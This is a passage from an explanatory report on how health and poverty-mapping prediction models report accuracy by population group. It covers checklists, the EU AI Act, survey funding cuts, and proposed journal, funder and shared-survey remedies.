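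TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for articles about models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. For the item that covers accuracy by group, authors should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. For other items, they should describe known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups, say whether they prepared the data and assessed outcomes consistently across groups, explain any steps they took to make the model fair, and discuss fairness when they interpret the results.

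The checklist doesn't specify groups, a measure or a minimum number of patients, so an article with one accuracy figure for men and one for women could satisfy the subgroup item. Altamirano and colleagues call its advice on subgroup analysis high-level, and Matos and colleagues say this and similar guidelines are cautious because there is no agreed definition of a fairness metric. A stricter list would have drawbacks, since the groups that matter differ between countries and diseases.

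STANDING Together, short for Standards for Data Diversity, Inclusivity and Generalisability, is a set of consensus recommendations for health data. They have no legal force. Most concern documentation, such as who is in a dataset, who is missing and how the categories came about. Under the others, people who use the data to develop or test a model should identify in advance the groups at risk of worse performance, then compare the model's performance across them.

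The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report accuracy by group. Its main duties apply to these systems, which it classes as high-risk because of what they are used for. The developer's technical documentation must state the system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for the specific people or groups it is meant for. The instructions for users must also give performance for these groups where appropriate. The Act doesn't set a maximum accuracy gap, so a system with a large but documented gap could meet these two duties.

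As adopted in 2024, the Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The dates may have changed since then, and the current consolidated text gives those in force.

### Would they cover a poverty map?

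| Standard | Binding? | Poverty map used by an aid agency |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | No | Suitable, if the developer or agency chooses to write one |
| TRIPOD+AI | No, though a journal can make it a condition of publication | Outside its scope, which is health prediction |
| STANDING Together | No | Outside its scope, which is health data |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems within its territorial scope | Usually outside; possibly inside for some European agencies |

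The Act lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits. A model that scores individual applicants from their phone records comes close to this description. A map that ranks districts is harder to classify because it assesses places, though its ranking may determine who is eligible.

Many programmes fall outside the Act anyway because of where they operate. The Act covers systems supplied in the EU, users based there, and systems whose output is used there. An African government that uses a model from American researchers to choose recipients in its own country would normally fall outside all three. An agency based in the EU could count as a user even when it works abroad, but the high-risk rules would apply only if its use of the map counted as high-risk. The Act also exempts systems used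 only for scientific research, which probably includes many published poverty maps until somebody uses them to distribute aid.

A requirement to test a model by group doesn't guarantee that outsiders will see the results. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes guidance from China's medical device regulator that calls for an analysis of how performance varies by age, gender, type of equipment and other factors. Its example is a program that detects narrowed coronary arteries. The regulator's website had too little information about the program, so the paper used a separate journal article that gave results by sex, age, region and scanner. Similarly, US rules don't require manufacturers seeking clearance to publish their supporting evidence in a peer-reviewed journal.

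### Have they changed practice?

The most encouraging figures come from the FDA summaries. Lin and colleagues found performance reported by group for 11 of 437 devices cleared before 2021 (2.5%) and 49 of 254 cleared from 2021 onwards (19.3%). They split the data at 2021 because the FDA issued recommendations on transparency and bias that year. The share of summaries with safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%, so the summaries did not become more detailed in every respect.

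Descriptions of the patients may also have improved. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 26 of 168 summaries from 2024 (15.5%) included race or ethnicity, compared with the 3.6% that Muralidharan and colleagues found for 1995 to 2023. The two teams may have used different criteria. The comparison also can't show that the recommendations caused any improvement, because the mix of devices and public attention to bias changed over the same years.

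Journal articles show no such clear rise. In the radiology review, the odds that a study described its patients by group rose by about 6.5% a year. The odds that it gave performance by group rose by an estimated 4% a year, but the 95% interval runs from a 4% annual fall to a 13% annual rise. Over ten years, the odds could have fallen by a third or more than tripled within that range. Walston and colleagues didn't detect an increase in performance reporting, but their data don't rule out a large one. They also found no sign that manufacturer-sponsored studies were more or less likely to report performance by group.

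Reviewers have started to grade studies against TRIPOD+AI, and the scores on its equity items are poor:

- *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* found that 1 of 36 studies considered health inequalities between groups.
- *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk* found that none of 7 did.
- *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* found that 1 of 9 studies fully reported how it addressed fairness, and that 6 reported nothing on the subject.

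A fourth review, *Risk prediction models for postoperative infections in patients with hip fractures*, graded 17 studies on similar items and found that none mentioned methods for addressing fairness. These grades are little guide to the checklist's influence, because a study written before 2024 could not have followed it. The items also concern inequality and fairness methods, so a study could fail both and still report its accuracy for women and men.

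Better reporting can't make up for small samples. Walston and colleagues estimated that 14 of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis detection software may be too small to compare women and men reliably. If a tenth of patients have the disease and the software finds 90% of cases, a study needs roughly 1,400 patients of each sex. Small studies would still be useful if they published the number of cases and errors in each group, because later researchers could pool the counts.

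## Why do development studies rarely report accuracy by group?

Nobody appears to have asked the makers of poverty maps why they don't report results for separate groups, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from what surveys contain, how reviewers compare studies, and what practitioners were advised to look for. In some cases researchers can't compare accuracy across groups, and in others they could but have little reason to.

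### Small samples and costly surveys

Aiken and colleagues wrote in their ten-country study that fairness had received little attention in poverty mapping partly because the data in low- and middle-income countries make it hard to evaluate maps rigorously.

Household surveys include too few people to represent small areas, as Ziulu, Meckler and colleagues (2022) explain in *Innovative Approaches to Creating Poverty Maps with New Data Sources*, a guide from the World Bank's evaluation office. The same limit applies to small groups, which makes accuracy hard to measure for them. The seven Demographic and Health Surveys in the ten-country study covered 1,000 to 5,000 clusters each. If researchers hold out a quarter of 1,000 clusters for testing, a minority that lives mainly in 4% of clusters will have about 10 test clusters. Rotating the test set until it has included every cluster raises that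 to 40, which is still too few to detect anything but a very large gap in accuracy.

Phone-based studies can lose even more cases, because they need people who appear in both the survey and the phone records. Ziulu and colleagues describe a project in northern Uganda that surveyed 9,037 households and found only 222 of them in the phone data. The researchers gave up on predicting individual households' wealth and instead averaged the survey by phone tower. The resulting models explained about 1% of the variation.

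Research teams can rarely collect more data. The World Bank's main household survey costs about US$1.7 million per country, and the Demographic and Health Surveys usually return to a country only every five years. *Using Earth Observation and Machine Learning for poverty mapping*, a University of Edinburgh summary of recent research, calls more and better training data "prohibitively expensive".

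These well-documented limits explain why a paper might not report accuracy for a small ethnic group, but not why it would leave out separate figures for urban and rural areas. If 40% of those 1,000 clusters are urban, the same test set has about 100 urban and 150 rural clusters.

### The Demographic and Health Surveys after the US cuts

The supply of reference data has become less secure since most of these studies appeared. Early in 2025 the US government cancelled a five-year contract, worth about US$237 million, for the next round of the Demographic and Health Surveys. Abdel Ghany (2026), in *Written evidence* to a British parliamentary committee, reports that this affected about 60 planned surveys, including surveys already in progress for 25 countries. The archive stayed online, but King reports in *Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) Data Again Available to New Users* that new researchers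 could no longer apply for the data and existing users couldn't add countries.

In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave ICF, the company that runs the programme, an emergency grant of US$39 million, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added US$4 million. Registration reopened, and the DHS Program now describes itself as continuing and revitalised. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), a report on a conference session that May, counts 15 surveys under way and six new datasets released in the previous six months. It also quotes an ICF representative as saying that funding was slowing.

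By the end of August 2026 the programme was running on a smaller scale. Abdel Ghany reports that the emergency money will pay to complete surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries, while technical support to other countries and research on survey methods have stopped. The Gates grant ends in June 2028, and there is no clear governance structure for the period after that.

Other surveys have been disrupted too. For *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), the UN Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys sent a questionnaire to statistical offices in 130 low- and middle-income countries and received 68 replies. Of the 65 offices to which the questions applied, 45 had lost funding that year, including all 11 from low-income countries. Those 45 offices reported 181 affected surveys, with about one in six cancelled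 and three in ten delayed. Only half of the offices replied, so the true figures could be better or worse.

The funding cuts can't explain why earlier studies left out group results, and researchers can still download old surveys for free. The cuts will matter later, as the newest survey in many countries gets older and tests against it mix the model's errors with real changes in wealth. Fifty-three percent of the offices that lost funding were turning, or planning to turn, to administrative records, data from citizens and other non-traditional sources. If those sources include poverty maps, governments will rely more on the maps as the surveys needed to check them become scarcer.

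### Places instead of people, and attributes nobody records

A satellite map gives one estimate per village, so researchers can't test its accuracy separately for women and men. An analyst could compare the village's estimate with each household's wealth, but the difference would include inequality within the village as well as the map's error. No reporting rule can remove this obstacle, but researchers can still compare the map's accuracy between regions, or between cities and villages.

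Ethnicity raises a different problem, because recording it can be dangerous. Before 1994, Rwandan identity cards stated whether the holder was Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. During the genocide, killers at roadblocks used the cards to pick out Tutsi. The government later removed ethnicity from the cards and has not collected it in censuses since. In some other countries the obstacle is legal. French law prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions.

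One of the best-known phone-based wealth maps, built by Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On in 2015, also covers Rwanda. According to Ziulu and colleagues, the team interviewed 856 subscribers by phone and then predicted the wealth of 1.5 million others. To test the model's accuracy by ethnicity, the team would have had to ask all 856 people their ethnicity and link the answers to records of where they went and whom they called. Most ethics boards would be reluctant to approve such a dataset, even for a useful audit.

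*Planetary Causal Inference* (Sakamoto, Jerzak and Daoud, 2024), a review of research on poverty with satellite images, points out that an attribute such as race may show in the built environment even if researchers exclude it from their data for legal or ethical reasons. A model could then be less accurate for one ethnic group because of how that group's neighbourhoods look from above, and researchers would not have the group labels to detect the difference.

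We can only infer how often missing data on group membership stops poverty-mapping researchers from reporting accuracy by group. None of the ten studies compared in the previous section is known to give this as a reason. Many countries record ethnicity, language or caste, and Kondmann and Zhu used such data to test predictions for tribal and lower-caste villages in India.

### One number per paper

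Poverty-mapping papers usually report their accuracy as R², the share of variation that a model explains, and reviewers compare them on it. For example, *A review of machine learning and satellite imagery for poverty prediction* (Hall, Dompae and colleagues, 2023) compares the R² of 60 papers from 2014 to 2021. The values ranged from 36% to 96%, with an average of 75%.

They then looked for features of a study that go with a higher score, using a regression suited to shares between 0 and 1:

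E(y | x) = Φ(α + xβ).

Here y is the share of variation explained, x lists a study's features, α and β are the numbers to be estimated, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The table converts the estimates into percentage points of variation explained.

| Feature of the study | Associated change | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts physical assets instead of income or consumption | +16.7 | Strong |
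| Combines deep learning with other machine learning, compared with deep learning alone | +13.8 | Strong |
| Uses other machine learning alone, compared with deep learning alone | +6.4 | Weak |
| Each additional dataset | +3.8 | Strong |
| Each additional step in preparing the images | +1.6 | Weak |
| Each later year of publication | +0.4 | None |
| Covers several countries instead of one | −1.1 | None |

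Sharper satellite images made no significant difference either, which surprised the researchers.

The associations may be unreliable because the papers predict different things in different places, and only seven combined the two kinds of learning. One passage also describes the coding of assets and income backwards, but the paper's main table and conclusions both indicate that assets are easier to predict.

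When a paper tested several models, Hall and colleagues kept the result of the most accurate one, and when it predicted several outcomes, they kept the main one. They had no variable for whether accuracy differed between groups. This suited their question of what makes predictions strong, but a study that carefully measured its accuracy within cities would look the same in their data as one that did not.

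Such comparisons also give authors a reason to leave out group results. In the invented country used earlier to explain R², the model scores 0.70 nationally but only 0.40 within cities and 0.40 within the countryside. An author who reported all three scores could look worse than a competitor who used the same model and published only the 0.70. This motive is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that anyone has acted on it.

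There is better evidence that group results are left out when studies are summarised after publication. Yeh and colleagues and Chi and colleagues both tested their maps within urban and rural areas. Ziulu and colleagues summarised the two studies for evaluators, but gave only the overall share of variation explained and left out these tests. An official who relied on the summary would not learn how much of the accuracy came from the difference between urban and rural areas.

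Some researchers have criticised the focus on accuracy, but mostly to ask for something else. Watmough, Brockington and colleagues (2025), in *A perspective on the interpretability of poverty maps derived from Earth Observation*, argue that models built on raw images often look highly accurate and turn out to be flawed in particular places. They want models that use features people can recognise, such as roads and building materials, and that draw on the knowledge of local users. Hall, Ohlsson and Rögnvaldsson (2022), in *Satellite Image and Machine Learning based Knowledge Extraction*, had already argued that the field needs models people can interpret if it is to be useful outside narrow groups. (Hall is an author of all three papers, so this is partly one team's position.)

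Interpretability and accuracy by group address different problems. A model that bases its estimates on roads and roofs may be easy to explain and still rank villages badly. Testing an opaque model by region can show that it fails in the north, but not why. The local flaws that concern Watmough and colleagues are a good reason to use interpretable models and also test their accuracy by group.

### What practitioners were told

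Research on algorithmic fairness developed largely around categories that US law protects, such as race and sex. Development guidance adopted that vocabulary. MIT D-Lab's *Exploring Fairness in Machine Learning for International Development* (2020), written with support from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), takes its starting definition from a research community that gives "race, sex, etc" as examples of demographics. The guide's first example is an algorithm that wrongly denies women small-business loans.

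That example involves individual applicants whose sex the lender knows, whereas a researcher with a map of 6 km squares has no data on individuals or their sex. Aiken and colleagues therefore had to adapt the idea. They compared urban and rural areas, partly because race, age and religion are correlated with urbanisation. The mismatch may have slowed other researchers, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the data problems.

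The guidance shows that the sector knew about unequal errors by 2020. It also describes how people can fail to take responsibility for them. USAID's model for such projects has a "technology partner" that builds the tool and a "development partner" that uses it. MIT D-Lab warns of "ethical fading", in which people stop seeing ethics as their job because they assume the technology has dealt with it. When something goes wrong, the blame may fall on a front-line worker, such as a loan officer, who had little control over the decision.

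Poverty maps fit this description well. A university team may publish a map without knowing who will use it, and an agency may use it years later without the test data. But MIT D-Lab drew these warnings from research on organisations in general, and did not measure how often these problems occur in poverty mapping.

The World Bank guide addressed evaluators who might use a map. Ziulu and colleagues rate each of five data sources on its availability, the aspect of poverty it correlates with, the expertise it requires and its cost, but not on its accuracy for different groups. The guide does mention that models based on internet connectivity seem to work better in cities and depend heavily on how many people are online. But an evaluator could follow its scheme without checking how well a map works in villages.

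Guidance for researchers had a similar gap in 2024. Sakamoto and colleagues set out a six-step procedure for using satellite images to study the causes of poverty. Its final checks include comparing different models, inspecting images by eye and asking whether results hold in new places. They discuss fairness separately, as a subject for future work.

This shows that an agency following published advice would have had little prompting to ask for group results, and the reporting standards described in the previous section mostly don't cover poverty maps. Users may still ask for group results, but requests between an agency and its contractor are seldom public.

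### The comparison that costs almost nothing

The strongest evidence against a purely practical explanation is that some comparisons take little extra work. Most household surveys label their clusters as urban or rural, so a researcher who has already tested a model can usually compute accuracy for each group without new interviews or a new model.

A breakdown by wealth takes just as little extra work, because researchers can sort the test places by the reference measure they already have. Yet only three of the ten studies compared earlier gave any result by wealth level, while six gave results for urban and rural areas separately. If missing data were the main obstacle, wealth would be the most common breakdown, because every study that tests a wealth map needs wealth data.

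A benchmark can also change the convention. *WILDS* includes a worst-group measure, so researchers who want to score well on it have to improve results for whichever of its urban and rural groups has the worse results. This gives them a reason to report accuracy by group, which competition elsewhere discourages.

### Matching remedies to obstacles

Three changes could plausibly raise reporting: journal rules, conditions set by funders, and validation surveys that many research teams share.

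| Obstacle | Effect on reporting | Evidence | Most useful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cases from small groups | Prevents precise results | Documented | Shared validation surveys with extra interviews in those groups |
| Cancelled and delayed surveys | Prevents up-to-date tests in some countries | Documented, but too recent to explain past practice | Stable survey funding |
| One estimate per place | Prevents comparing women and men | Follows from the method | None for maps of areas |
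| Attributes that are unrecorded, illegal to collect or dangerous to hold | Prevents the comparison | Documented in some countries; effect on papers inferred | Testing by a trusted statistical office, where collection is lawful and safe |
| Competition on R² | Discourages | The comparisons are documented; the motive is inferred | Journal rules and benchmarks |
| Builders separate from users | Discourages | A general warning, not measured for poverty maps | Funder conditions |
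| Nobody asks for the figures | Discourages | Inferred from published guidance | Funder conditions |

A journal rule would be the quickest to introduce. Editors could require separate results for urban and rural places, with the number of test cases in each, whenever the test data include those labels. Authors who left the results out would have to say why. Publishing weaker-looking figures would no longer put authors at a disadvantage, because competitors would have to publish theirs too. The rule would not cover maps that companies or agencies produce without submitting to a journal. Many of the 60 papers that Hall and colleagues collected were preprints, working papers or other reports, so conferences and research institutes would need similar rules.

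Before one of those maps guides spending, funders could require a contract that states which groups matter to the programme, who will test the map on them and who will pay for the test. MIT D-Lab recommends spreading accountability across engineers, data collectors and users. This is sensible in principle, but the contract should still name one party that has to deliver the figures, since a shared duty is easy to neglect. USAID was once the obvious funder to set such terms, because it supported the guidance and paid for most of the surveys. Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* reports that the US government terminated nearly half of the agency's multiyear awards by value in early 2025, so development banks and foundations would now have to set the terms instead.

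Rules and contracts can't create missing data, but a shared validation survey could, if it interviewed extra people from small groups and nobody used its data to train a model. A US$1.7 million survey shared by 20 mapping projects would cost each project US$85,000. Adding a few hundred interviews to a survey that a country already plans would probably be cheaper. The statistical office could keep sensitive attributes to itself, accept predictions from researchers and return only group results, with safeguards against repeated queries that expose individuals. In a country like Rwanda, it may be right not to ask about ethnicity at all and to accept that accuracy can't be compared across ethnic groups.

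Such a survey needs an organisation to run it and a donor to pay for it. The UN task force plans to report on long-term solutions for demographic and health surveys in March 2027, fifteen months before the Gates grant runs out.
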